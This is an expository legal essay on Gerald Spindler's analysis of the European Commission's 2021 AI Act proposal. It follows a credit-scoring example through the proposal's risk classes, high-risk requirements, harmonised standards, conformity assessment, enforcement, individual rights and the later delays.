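# Gerald Spindler on the EU's proposed AI Act: risk classes, standards, enforcement and liability

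## Spindler's writings and the 2021 proposal

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published the first draft on 21 April 2021. It proposed to ban a few uses of AI, allow the sale of certain risky systems only if they met detailed requirements, and leave the rest almost unregulated. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, then revised the draft. The final law, *Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), in English Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is dated 13 June 2024 and appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

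Gerald Spindler read the 2021 draft as a private lawyer, concerned mainly with who can sue whom. He had trained in economics and law, and held a chair at the University of Göttingen for civil law, commercial law and the law of multimedia and telecommunications. The Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law's *In remembrance of Gerald Spindler* (2023) also lists corporate and capital markets law, internet and IT law, and copyright law among his fields. He had long been interested in liability for computers. He wrote a study on the responsibilities of IT manufacturers and users for Germany's federal IT security office in 2007, and a paper on liability for robots for Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He died on 11 September 2023, aged 62.

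The AI Act is dated nine months later, so everything Spindler wrote about it concerns a draft. Some of the rules he criticised changed afterwards, so anyone who quotes him on the AI Act needs to check whether the rule he was discussing became law.

### The texts

Spindler's *Der Vorschlag der EU-Kommission für eine Verordnung zur Regulierung der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2021) appeared in the June issue of *Computer und Recht*, a German journal of IT law, only two months after the Commission's April draft. The fourteen-page article deals with the draft as a whole, covering its approach, instruments, quality and context.

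Later that year, Spindler published a narrower article, *Algorithms, credit scoring, and the new proposals of the EU* (2021), in the *Law and Financial Markets Review*. It discussed the April 2021 draft alongside another Commission proposal, for a new Consumer Credit Directive. Both apply to credit scoring, since the draft classed programs that estimate whether a borrower will repay as high-risk, and consumer credit law governs how lenders check borrowers.

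In September 2022 the Commission added two draft directives on liability, a revision of the existing one on defective products and a new one on AI. Spindler discussed both in *Different Approaches for Liability of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and argued for stricter liability than the Commission had proposed. The paper, dated 15 January 2023, was written for a colloquium in Münster and fills nearly sixty pages of the colloquium volume, *Liability for AI*, edited by Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer.

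Spindler's part in Hilgendorf and Roth-Isigkeit's *Die neue Verordnung der EU zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2023) is harder to identify. This German handbook reprints the April 2021 draft and in places follows it through the compromise texts of the French and Czech presidencies of the Council. Spindler is one of twelve contributors, but the table of contents gives no author for any of the ten chapters. The fifth, on the requirements for high-risk systems, seems the most likely to be his, though this is a guess based only on its headings. They run from risk management through data governance and technical documentation to robustness, accuracy and IT security, and Spindler used almost the same headings in the same order elsewhere.

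The "elsewhere" refers to Spindler's longest treatment, *The EU Commission's Proposals for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which fills the first 61 pages of Spindler and Muriel Ciceri's open-access volume *Challenges of Law and Technology* (2023). The chapter's first part covers the draft AI Act more or less article by article, and the second covers the two liability drafts in the same way. Göttingen University Press added the chapter to its repository on 19 December 2023, three months after Spindler's death.

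The first part is older than that date suggests. Spindler reports that the Commission has "just recently" published its liability proposals, but a paragraph later he still expects one in the second half of 2021. The text evidently builds on an earlier one, presumably the June 2021 article. Spindler works throughout from the Commission's original draft. He does not discuss the Council's version of 25 November 2022 or the negotiations between the institutions that began in June 2023, both of which Ashkar and Schröder (2024) record in *Das Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz der Europäischen Union (KI-Verordnung)*.

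In the chapter, Spindler usually writes "operator" where the official English text of the draft has "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system and markets it under their own name. This can mislead, because the draft uses "operator" as the collective term for everyone with duties, including importers and professional users.

### The proposal in outline

In the German version of its explanatory memorandum, which the Council of the EU circulated, the Commission justified the draft by saying that AI could do the most good in fields such as health, climate, finance, mobility and agriculture. It also said that the same techniques could create new risks for individuals and society. Spindler gives more concrete examples of these risks: social scoring used to filter out disliked minorities, facial recognition that produces a profile of someone's movements, and training data that lead a system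 to discriminate.

Before it proposed the AI Act in 2021, the Commission had published a White Paper in February 2020 and consulted on it, and both the Parliament and the Council had asked for action that October. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a group of outside experts convened by the Commission, had the most influence on the content of the rules. It had written ethics guidelines in 2019 and a self-assessment checklist in 2020. According to Spindler, the Commission essentially built the requirements for high-risk systems out of the group's recommendations and that checklist. The proposal would therefore make following this previously voluntary advice a condition for selling such systems.

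In legal form, though, the draft was a market law. The Commission based it mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules so that goods and services can move freely between member states. The EU has no general power to legislate on technology, or on fundamental rights as such. The Council of the EU explained in its later draft that common rules for putting AI systems on the market would let those systems benefit from free movement. The AI Act as adopted is still based on Article 114, together with Article 16 on data protection.

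Spindler attributes the Commission's choice of a regulation to the worry that each country would write its own AI law. Several member states, including Germany, were considering national strategies. An EU regulation applies directly and in the same words everywhere, whereas each member state writes a directive into national law in its own way.

Spindler describes the declared goal of the high-risk rules as protecting fundamental rights, in particular free expression, non-discrimination and data protection. The Commission was therefore using its power to regulate the market for a purpose that had much to do with rights, and much of what he found awkward in the draft comes from this combination.

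The Commission sorted AI systems by risk. Spindler names three levels, unacceptable, high, and "low or minimal", but most accounts split the last into two and count four. The Commission wanted to prohibit practices in the highest level: manipulating people subliminally in ways that cause physical or psychological harm, exploiting vulnerable groups to the same effect, social scoring by public authorities, and, with wide exceptions, live facial recognition by the police in public places.

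The next class was high-risk systems, which companies could sell only if the systems met requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. This class included AI used as a safety component of products like machinery and medical devices, and a list of sensitive uses such as choosing job applicants or assessing students.

The main duty for a third group of systems was transparency. People should know when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. A system in this group could also count as high-risk, in which case both sets of duties applied.

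All other AI systems, the great majority, faced no new obligations. The Commission hoped that their providers would voluntarily adopt the high-risk requirements through codes of conduct. Spindler doubted that they would, because the proposal offered nothing comparable to the legal benefit that companies get under EU data protection law for signing up to an approved code. He could not see why a firm would take on costly duties that the law did not require.

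The AI Act as adopted keeps these levels. It bans more practices than the 2021 proposal did and adds separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind today's chatbots.

Spindler favoured concentrating the heavy duties on one class of AI systems because he thought authorities had little chance of supervising all AI, given how fast the systems change, and would do better to watch the dangerous ones closely. He also noted that the European Commission had rejected the option of requiring official approval before use, roughly as a regulator must approve a medicine before it is sold. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a panel that advised the federal government, had discussed that option in its 2019 report. The European Commission instead required providers of high-risk systems outside ordinary products to register them in a public EU database, and gave the authorities power to step in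 later.

### Product safety law as the model

The Commission based the draft's regulatory mechanisms on the New Legislative Framework, which the EU already uses to regulate toys, lifts and medical devices.

Legislators set essential requirements in general terms, for instance that toys for very small children must not have parts on which a child could choke. Private standards bodies then work out what this means in practice. The European standard for toys includes a test with a small cylinder about the size of a young child's throat, and any part that fits inside is too small.

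A manufacturer who follows the standard enjoys a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities presume that the toy meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary. A manufacturer with a different design may show in another way that the toy is just as safe, but this takes more proof, and for toys it requires an independent testing body. Either way, the manufacturer assembles the technical file, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the toy, all without an official's approval. Market surveillance authorities later take toys off the shelves, test them, and can order a recall.

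The EU regulates cars and aircraft differently, under what lawyers call the Old Approach. The legislation itself contains the detailed technical requirements, and an authority has to approve the type before anyone sells it. The Commission kept such products almost entirely out of the draft AI Act. Spindler lists eight regulations and directives, on vehicles, ships, railways and aviation, to which only one review clause of the draft would have applied.

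The Commission intended the AI rules to supplement the existing rules for products under the newer method. The maker of a lift with an AI safety component would check the component in the same procedure as the lift. Spindler saw the real novelty in the treatment of what he calls stand-alone AI, software that belongs to no physical product and may run on a server. For the first time, such software would go through a conformity procedure and carry a CE mark under rules that apply across all sectors. Since the mark can't be physically attached to software, the Commission allowed it to go on the packaging or in the documentation.

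The method is harder to apply to software than to toys. The harm from a toy is physical, and people largely agree on how to measure it. A program that ranks job applicants can do harm by treating women or older people unfairly, and there is no comparable test for that. Spindler argues that once the risks include impairments of fundamental rights, so many undefined factors come in that benchmarks become difficult to set. This doesn't show that the method must fail for software, and he did not think it would. But the presumption of conformity is only as reliable as the standard behind it, and most of the standards for AI did not yet exist.

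### What authorities do and what victims do

Spindler's field is private law, but the draft AI Act is public law, and this difference matters for almost everything he writes about damages.

If a wheel comes off a toy car and a child chokes on it, the market surveillance authority can order a recall and may fine the manufacturer. It could have done the same before the accident if an inspector had noticed the loose wheel, because it enforces the rules whether or not anyone has been harmed. But any fine goes to the state, not to the family.

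To get compensation, the parents have to sue under liability law. They must show that the child was injured, that the toy caused the injury and, depending on the legal basis, that the manufacturer was careless or the toy was defective. Liability applies only after harm has occurred, but a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

The Commission's draft AI Act proposed duties for companies, powers for authorities and fines, but no claim for damages for people injured by AI systems. Spindler nonetheless expected the regulation to lead to civil claims through national law. In Germany, he expected this to happen through section 823(2) of the Civil Code, which gives a claim to the victim of a breach of certain protective rules. Two drafts on liability followed in 2022, in addition to this national route.

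Spindler favoured the choice of product safety law as the model. He called the draft a "courageous attempt" and approved of its grading by risk, its single law for all sectors, and its use of harmonised standards that let developers show their own equivalent solution. His main complaint about the model was that the Commission had not applied it strictly enough, since the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems could check their own work without an outside body.

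## Which AI systems the proposal covers and what it demands of them

Under the Commission's proposal, a company's duties depended on whether its program was an AI system, whether the proposal banned that use of it, whether it was high-risk because of the product it belonged to or the field in which people used it, and whether the company had to tell anyone that AI was involved.

As a test case, suppose a bank trains a credit-scoring program on its old loan files to estimate how likely each new applicant is to repay a consumer loan.

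### What counts as AI

The Commission defined an AI system in Article 3(1) as software that can produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set. Its developers also had to have used at least one technique listed in Annex I. The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods such as expert systems (programs that apply rules specialists wrote), and statistical, search and optimisation methods. The Commission could update the list without a new law.

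The bank's program clearly qualifies. A much older kind of scorecard, which adds points for a steady job and subtracts them for missed payments, also qualifies if a statistician worked out the points.

In his chapter in Spindler and Muriel Ciceri's volume, Spindler thought a list that could grow with the technology was useful, but called the definition "somewhat eclectic and too broad". He considered AI's characteristic features to be that its behaviour is unpredictable and that nobody can trace how it reaches its results (the "black box effect"). The Commission mentioned neither feature, so its definition covered ordinary deterministic software and was much broader than the one the High-Level Expert Group had used.

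Ebers, Hoch and colleagues (2021), in *The European Commission’s Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, made the same complaint more precisely on behalf of the Robotics and AI Law Society. A wide definition does little harm in the list of prohibitions, because a banned practice hurts people just as much when the software follows fixed rules. But it is a problem for the high-risk duties, which the Commission justified by the opacity, complexity, data dependence and autonomy of machine learning. Simple rule-based programs have little of any of these.

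This seems right, up to a point. An auditor will find a fault in a simple scorecard much faster than in a more complex system, which is a reason for lighter duties on such programs. But a simple scorecard can also turn down women more often than men for no good reason, and an easily read rule doesn't help the applicants it rejects.

The AI Act as adopted drops the list of techniques. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. A recital (in the explanatory text before the articles) excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people. This resolves much of the objection, though the black-box effect is still not part of the definition. It also remains unclear whether the old scorecard counts as an AI system. CEPS (2025) found the term ambiguous for credit scoring and asked supervisors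 for early guidance to avoid over-regulating well-established statistical models.

The proposal also covered companies outside the EU if someone used their system's output inside it, such as an American firm that sold scores to a German bank. Spindler welcomed this, and noted that traditional product safety law would have put the duties on the importer instead. The proposal did not exempt open-source software, and Ebers and colleagues feared that academics who published a model would count as providers. The final AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and most open-source systems that are not prohibited, high-risk or subject to disclosure duties.

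### Prohibited practices

Social scoring is the practice banned in Article 5 that comes closest to what the bank does. But the Commission banned it only for public authorities, and only if the score led to worse treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment out of proportion to the person's behaviour. Spindler thought the second condition created considerable legal uncertainty because it requires weighing interests. Ebers and colleagues cite his 2021 article for this point and add that an authority could always say the score had not been decisive. They also ask why the ban should not cover private scoring for credit or housing.

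The AI Act extends the ban to private companies but keeps the proportionality test, so the uncertainty now affects banks too. A score based on income and payment history is obviously relevant to a loan, but one based on an applicant's friends on social media would be much harder to defend.

Spindler read the proposed ban on manipulation as spelling out what EU law on unfair commercial practices already forbade. The ban required physical or psychological harm, so it would not have covered a banking app that nudged customers into loans they could not afford, unless the debt damaged their physical or mental health. The adopted AI Act refers instead to "significant harm", which can be financial according to its recitals.

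Spindler's sharpest criticism in this part is that the exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition opened the door to the technology. The police could still use it to look for victims, prevent attacks or find suspects, usually with a court's permission. Ebers and colleagues expected police to meet the conditions regularly, since the exception for suspects covered offences with maximum sentences as low as three years. The AI Act raises this threshold to four years and limits the exception to a list of crimes.

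### High-risk by product or by field of use

Article 6(1) classed an AI system as high-risk if it was a product covered by the laws in Annex II, or the safety component of one, and those laws required an outside body to check the product. Software that controls a surgical robot could qualify, but the bank's program is not part of any such product.

A credit-scoring system was high-risk under Article 6(2) of the proposal, which referred to the uses listed in Annex III. The annex covered eight areas, among them education, employment, policing and access to essential services. Point 5(b) named systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. The Commission made an exception for small providers, meaning firms with fewer than fifty employees and a modest turnover, that put a system into service for their own use. The exception is hard to justify from the applicant's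 side, since a biased score from a small lender does the same damage as one from a large lender. The AI Act as adopted drops it and instead exempts systems for detecting financial fraud.

Article 7 let the Commission add uses to Annex III only if they fell within its eight areas and were at least as risky as those already listed. The Commission had to consider, for example, whether a system had already caused harm and how much power its user had over the people affected. Spindler doubted that the list was complete, or that an annual review could keep up with the market. Ebers and colleagues said the list omitted insurance premiums, housing, and software that predicts where crimes will happen. They wanted the Commission to be able to add whole new areas after consulting the public.

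A provider can look up whether its system is on a fixed list, which is an advantage over a general clause on "dangerous AI", where every provider would have to guess. The AI Act keeps the list and adds life and health insurance, but the Commission still cannot add a new area.

Spindler also cites Ebert and Spiecker genannt Döhmann, who asked in *Die EU als Trendsetter weltweiter KI-Regulierung* whether the police could now use lie detectors, contrary to the previous understanding of criminal procedure, because Annex III classed them as high-risk. The Commission had addressed this in a recital, which states that a high-risk classification does not make a use lawful if other law forbids it.

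The main change to this part of the law is Article 6(3) of the AI Act. Under it, a system in a listed field is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or merely prepares a human assessment. A program that sorts incoming loan documents by type could be exempt. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so it excludes the scoring program, because credit scoring is profiling. The exemption partly addresses the complaint that the proposal covered too much, but the provider decides whether it applies, and Ebers and colleagues had already criticised the proposal for leaving providers too much discretion.

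### Duties to disclose

The disclosure duties in Article 52 covered chatbots, deepfakes, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. If the bank took loan applications through a chatbot, it would have had to tell applicants they were talking to a machine. Spindler called these duties well-intentioned but pointed out that they gave applicants no right to refuse the chatbot and speak to a person.

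The article did not cover the scoring program itself. The proposal did not require the bank to tell applicants that an AI system had scored them or why their score was low. Ebers and colleagues considered the absence of individual rights one of the draft's most serious faults. Under the adopted AI Act, the bank has to tell applicants that it uses the system, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Applicants still have no general right to deal with a human instead.

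### What high-risk systems must satisfy

The bank developed its program for its own use, so it is both provider and user and has to meet Articles 9 to 15 as well as the duties of users. Spindler came closest to calling a duty impossible when he discussed distributors, who had to ensure that the provider had met its obligations. He could not see how a shop could verify the provider's risk management. He did not call any of Articles 9 to 15 impossible to comply with.

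Article 9 required providers to manage risk by identifying risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reducing them throughout the system's life. Testing, however, only had to cover the intended use. Spindler found the elements of risk management familiar from other fields and stressed that the Commission accepted some remaining risk. He thought the risk management duty was so comprehensive that it gave little help in deciding whether a provider had broken a specific obligation.

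Article 10, which covers data, was the most disputed requirement. Spindler thought the law had to control training data, because these data largely determine what a learning system does and data protection law often does not apply to them. Developers frequently use synthetic or anonymised data, which are no longer personal. But the Commission went further and required data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete".

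The bank cannot meet this rule if it is read literally. Among a hundred thousand old loan files, some will contain a wrong income or an outdated address. The files cannot be complete either, because the bank doesn't know whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

Spindler nonetheless called these demands "actually self-evident", while Ebers and colleagues called freedom from errors "quite impossible to meet". They added that some privacy techniques deliberately add noise to data, and proposed requiring providers only to take appropriate measures against errors. Spindler may have read the article in light of its recital, which asked for data that were sufficiently good for the system's purpose. Ebers and colleagues had the better argument, because the article itself had no such qualification and a breach could cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, as much as a prohibited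 practice. The AI Act now requires data to be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible".

Their other objection to Article 10 is harder to fix by redrafting. Providers had to examine their data for bias, but the Commission did not define bias, and different ideas of fairness conflict. If 5% of borrowers in one group default and 10% in another, a bank that treats everyone with the same score alike will probably reject more people from the second group. To approve the same share of each group, it has to treat people with the same score differently. The proposal did not specify which approach the bank should choose.

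The bank may need to know applicants' ethnicity or health to look for such bias, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally forbids it to process that data. The proposal's Article 10(5) allowed the processing under safeguards, and Spindler noted that it did not require full anonymisation where that would defeat the purpose.

Articles 11 and 12 required technical documentation and automatic logs. Spindler regarded the documentation as the basis for any later check, and the logs as the Commission's response to the black-box problem. The logs are only a partial response, since they can show that the program gave an applicant a score of 412 on a certain day, from certain inputs, but not why.

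Article 13 required providers to give users instructions covering the system's accuracy, known risks and the data behind it. Spindler valued the information on data most, because without it a user cannot judge what the system learned from. Ebers and colleagues objected that the Commission required results to be interpretable but did not explain what "interpretable" meant.

Spindler and Ebers and colleagues disagreed more clearly about human oversight. Article 14 of the draft required that a person be able to understand the system, resist the tendency to accept its recommendations blindly, and stop it. Spindler considered this requirement reasonable. Ebers and colleagues thought the words "fully understand" would indirectly ban some opaque systems, because nobody fully understands them. The final AI Act says the person must "properly understand" the system's relevant capacities and limitations,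 which a trained loan officer could do.

Spindler found that Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, left largely open how robust a system had to be. He approved of its rule on feedback loops, in which a system learns from its own earlier results. If a bank lends only to applicants its program approves and then retrains the program on those loans, the new data cannot show which rejected applicants would have repaid. Providers had to mitigate such loops, though not necessarily eliminate them.

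The proposal let banks build the new risk management, documentation and logs into the internal controls that banking law already required, with their usual supervisor overseeing them. A credit bureau such as Germany's Schufa, which is not a bank, had no such framework. Langenbucher (2021), in *A European regulation of credit scoring?*, found a troubling lack of standardised rules for credit bureaus across the EU.

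### What users must do

If the bank bought its program from a software company, that company would be the provider and the bank only a user. Article 29 then required the bank to follow the instructions, monitor the system, report serious incidents, keep the logs it controlled and make sure the data it fed in were relevant.

Spindler was surprised at how little the Commission said about this last point, since much of the training of AI systems takes place at the user's end. The article addressed it only with the word "relevant". Article 28 narrowed the gap by making a user who substantially modified a system its provider, with all of a provider's duties. A bank that retrained a purchased program on its own customers' data might well become a provider, although it would be hard to say exactly when.

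Ebers and colleagues thought that users had too few duties for a different reason. Under the GDPR, the bank has to assess the risks because it decides how to use the data, whereas the proposal gave this task to the developer. They suggested that users should also carry out an impact assessment. The AI Act requires one from public bodies and from some private deployers, including those that use AI for credit scoring. It also requires deployers who control the input data to ensure that the data are "sufficiently representative" as well as relevant.

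### General-purpose models

Every test for high-risk systems in the proposal depended on what the provider intended the system to do. That works for a credit-scoring program, but a large language model can draft letters, write code or assess a loan application, and its developer may not have specifically intended any of these uses. Spindler's chapter does not discuss such models. Ebers and colleagues saw the problem in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. They wrote that someone might build a general-use system into a high-risk one while the original developer had little or no influence over compliance, and they asked the Commission to clarify who was responsible.

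Legislators agreed on the outline of the AI Act only in December 2023, after almost three days of negotiations. In *GPAI-Modelle und das erste KI-Gesetz der Welt*, Schwartmann and Köhler still regarded many details as disputed. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models, whatever the models are used for, to document them, supply information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate and reduce "systemic" risks. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

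A bank that builds its scoring program on a language model is still the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. It can now demand documentation from the model's developer, but it has no practical way to independently check the enormous body of text the model was trained on.

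## Standards, conformity assessment and enforcement

Under the proposal, a software company that wants to sell a credit-scoring program to banks would have to show, before the first sale, that the program meets Articles 9 to 15. Those articles use general terms. For example, they require an "appropriate" level of accuracy but set no limit on how many good borrowers the program may wrongly reject. The Commission left such details to standards.

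### From request to standard

The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards organisations, to write a standard. Experts draft it in committees, and many of them work for companies the standard will affect. The national members then vote on it. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, Article 40 gives anyone who follows it a presumption of conformity, but only for the requirements it covers. For example, a company that follows a standard on accuracy still has to prove in some other way that its training data meet the Act's requirements.

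The Commission requested standards for AI in May 2023, a year before the law was final. The request covered ten subjects, including human oversight, robustness, cybersecurity and providers' quality management.

The economic case for this method is strong. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) argues that standards reduce legal uncertainty, put competitors on an equal footing and spare each company the cost of researching its own solution. It also notes that nobody yet understands well how the AI standards will affect different industries. Standards bodies can revise a standard without amending the law, which took the EU more than three years to pass. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, describe harmonised standards and the CE mark as established tools that already apply to a wide range of products.

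Article 41 of the proposal let the Commission write "common specifications" itself where standards were missing or, in its view, inadequate. Providers could depart from these too, but had to justify that their solution was equivalent. The AI Act makes common specifications more of a last resort. The Commission must first request a standard, and can step in only if the standards bodies refuse, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate one, for instance one that neglects fundamental rights.

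### Standards and fundamental rights

Spindler approved of the use of standards but expected benchmarks to be hard to set once the law protects rights as well as safety. De Vries, Kanevskaia and De Jager (2023) go further and question whether standards, a method developed for the health and safety of physical goods, transfer easily to AI.

The conflict between treating applicants with equal scores equally and approving equal shares of each group shows the difficulty best. An engineer can measure how far a program departs from either rule, but choosing between them is a political decision. A committee that writes one of the rules into a standard makes that decision for every provider who wants the presumption of conformity. The committee could instead require providers only to record which rule they chose and why, but then a rejected applicant would learn very little from the presumption about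 whether the program was fair.

Tretow (2026), in *Die Prüfungskompetenz der Europäischen Kommission bei der Veröffentlichung von harmonisierten Normen*, denies that AI is special in this respect. A standard for building products that tries to exclude every theoretical risk also restricts manufacturers for the sake of health, and somebody has to weigh health against manufacturers' freedom. This seems right, but it is only a limited defence of the method, because if every standard contains such choices, somebody accountable ought to check them.

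Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission has to review the substance of a standard before publishing a reference to it. Under the EU's 2012 Standardisation Regulation, the Commission must publish the reference if the standard satisfies the requirements it is supposed to cover. In a 2020 opinion for Germany's economics ministry, Dingemann and Kottmann took this to mean a largely formal comparison between the standard and the Commission's request. One of their reasons was that no committee of member states takes part at this stage, and they thought a real review of substance should involve one. Tretow answers that the committee's absence proves little, because any member state or the Parliament can object to a standard before or after publication. In Tretow's view, the Commission must review the substance. It may rely on the experts for technical details unless something suggests an error,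 but it must examine value judgments more closely.

The answer also affects what courts can review. The EU's Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, without settling what follows from that. If the Commission only compares documents, judges have little to review. If publication means the Commission considers the standard lawful, as Tretow argues, the Court can examine that judgment in full and strike down the publication. Gerdemann and Wöbbeking, whose commentary on Article 40 Tretow discusses, reach a similar conclusion for the AI Act on different grounds. They argue that leaving political choices to private bodies without full judicial review would violate the EU treaties.

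The law has less control over who takes part. Standards bodies have to involve small firms, consumer groups and other social interests, and their EU grants normally depend on it, but it is unclear whether failing to do so invalidates a standard. Tretow is confident that serious departures from the rules on the Commission's request would invalidate one, but does not list the participation rules alongside them. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* warns that the wider consultation the AI Act provides for is not binding, which leaves large corporations free to dominate. Spindler's remark about benchmarks fits with these criticisms, but it is not an argument about participation or judicial review.

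### Self-assessment and notified bodies

Under Article 43 of the proposal, most of the systems listed in Annex III, including our scoring program, were to undergo internal control, a procedure described in Annex VI. The company's own staff check its quality management, compare the technical documentation with the legal requirements, and confirm that the program was developed as documented. The company then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, and nobody outside the company has to examine the program first.

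A bank that had built the program itself would have faced slightly more scrutiny, because the proposal made the assessment part of the banking supervisor's regular review. The AI Act drops this special rule.

The proposal treated remote biometric identification, such as face recognition on a station camera, more strictly. If the provider had fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, it could choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body. Otherwise it had to use a notified body. Under Annex VII, the notified body would inspect the provider's quality management and documentation, have full access to the training and test data, and be able to run its own tests. The certificate would last at most five years. Oddly, late standards would make the checks on biometric systems stricter, because without a standard the provider could not choose internal control.

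Where an outside body already checks a product, such as a surgical robot, it checks the AI requirements too.

The European Commission's *Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), the German text of the proposal, justified the light treatment of most Annex III systems on the grounds that professional certifiers had more experience with product safety, while expertise in auditing AI was only starting to build up. The Commission wanted to limit outside checks at first, and kept the power to extend them later.

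That is a fair reason for a temporary arrangement, but the AI Act has kept it. Spindler objected to it, and the Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* calls for independent audits of high-risk systems. Outside checks can also fail. TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, audited the French breast-implant maker PIP for years while the company was filling implants with industrial silicone.

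Self-assessment seems a worse fit for a program that scores applicants than for a toy. A parent can see that a toy's wheel is loose and complain to the shop, but a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection and can't tell whether the program rejects people like them too often. If the provider overlooks that bias before the sale, there may be nobody able to notice it afterwards.

### Supervision after the sale

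The proposal relied heavily on later supervision to make up for this. Article 61 required providers to collect data on how their systems performed in use. Article 62 gave them 15 days from learning of a serious incident, or of a malfunction that breached fundamental rights law, to report it. It is hard to say what would trigger a report for a scoring program, since bias would show up only in statistics that the provider might never compile.

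Article 64 of the proposed Act gave the authorities considerable powers of investigation, including full access to training and test data and, if necessary, the source code. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, could request documentation and ask for a technical test. The adopted AI Act keeps these powers but allows access to source code only if tests and documents have not been enough.

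If an authority found a breach, it could order the provider to correct the system or take it off the market. Article 67 also covered systems that complied with the regulation but still endangered people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Suppose the scoring program passes every test, and a researcher then finds that it systematically turns down single mothers. The authority could order changes or a withdrawal without proving that the provider had broken the AI rules. Hilgendorf and Roth-Isigkeit's handbook discusses such systems alongside the fixed risk classes, as systems that pose a risk in the individual case. The rule is now Article 82 of the AI Act. The presumption of conformity helps a provider prove compliance, but an authority can still order changes to a compliant system or its withdrawal if it poses such a risk.

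Article 71 of the proposal set maximum fines of €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, for prohibited practices and breaches of the data requirements. The maximum was €20 million or 4% for most other breaches, and €10 million or 2% for giving authorities false information. The final AI Act raises the maximum for prohibited practices to €35 million or 7%. But it moves breaches of the data requirements into the middle group, where the limit is now €15 million or 3%, half the maximum proposed for those breaches.

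These powers are of little use without staff to use them. The Commission estimated that each member state would need one to 25 more full-time staff. Spindler favoured a narrow high-risk class because of a shortage of capacity. That shortage is also a reason to distrust self-assessment, which works only if companies expect to be checked.

The staff are also spread over many authorities. The proposal left enforcement to the member states, assigning oversight of banks to financial supervisors and of police systems largely to data protection authorities, with a European board to coordinate them. The AI Act keeps most of this, though the Commission itself supervises general-purpose models.

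The Bundestag's digital committee held a hearing on national implementation on 15 May 2024. *Nationale Spielräume bei der Umsetzung des europäischen Gesetzes über Künstliche Intelligenz* (Kilian, 2024), submitted for the hearing, gave the AI industry association's views on the structure of supervision, among other things. Germany missed the August 2025 deadline for naming its authorities. In February 2026 the cabinet approved a bill that would give the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy, telecommunications, post and railways, and make BaFin, the financial supervisor, responsible for banks. Germany's data protection authorities had proposed themselves as AI supervisors. Spain created a new agency for AI, AESIA, whose *Conformity assessment guideline* explains the procedures to providers.

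Under the German plan, the Bundesnetzagentur would probably supervise the software company that sells a scoring program, and BaFin the bank that uses it. Each authority knows its own field, but neither would be responsible for the whole process from the training data to the rejected loan.

### What affected people can do

The rejected applicant had no role in any of this, and the proposal gave people no right to complain to the market surveillance authority. Ebers and colleagues sharply criticised the lack of individual rights. Spindler's narrower point about chatbots did not concern complaints, and there is no good basis for attributing a criticism of the missing complaint right to him.

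The legislators partly filled the gap. Article 85 of the AI Act, in the Universität Potsdam's *Die Bestimmungen der KI-VO (EU) 2024/1689 und die jeweils zugehörigen Erwägungsgründe* (2025), lets anyone with reason to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority has to take the complaint into account in its work, but the article does not set a deadline or entitle the complainant to a decision. This is much weaker than the GDPR, which lets a person go to court if the data protection authority ignores a complaint for three months.

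The right to an explanation in Article 86 is more useful for a rejected loan applicant, but it applies only to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The applicant has to ask the bank, which may know little about how a purchased program works. *The European Union's AI Act* (2025), an open-access chapter, concludes that the law ["may deliver far less than it promises"].

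### Late standards and later duties

The standards bodies missed the deadline of 30 April 2025 set in the Commission's request. *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a paper on medical devices from that month, described the delay as surmountable because companies could still refer to the state of the art, but predicted problems and extra costs for developers and notified bodies. The first draft standard, on quality management, reached public comment only in October 2025.

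The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, citing the missing standards and the slow appointment of authorities and assessment bodies. It could have tried to use common specifications in place of the missing standards, since a missed deadline is one of the grounds for writing them. The 2026 amendments instead moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

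At the same time, the legislators changed which products the Act covers. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), AI built into machinery no longer falls directly under the full high-risk duties, and manufacturers follow the EU's Machinery Regulation instead. The aim was to avoid two parallel sets of rules without lowering protection.

The delay was reasonable from the point of view of a small provider, who would otherwise have had to work out alone what "appropriate" accuracy means, but it disadvantages applicants even beyond 2027. The right to an explanation depends on the system being high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it before the new date. The AI Act also generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that sells its scoring program to banks in November 2027 may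 therefore never have to assess it if it makes no significant changes to the design.

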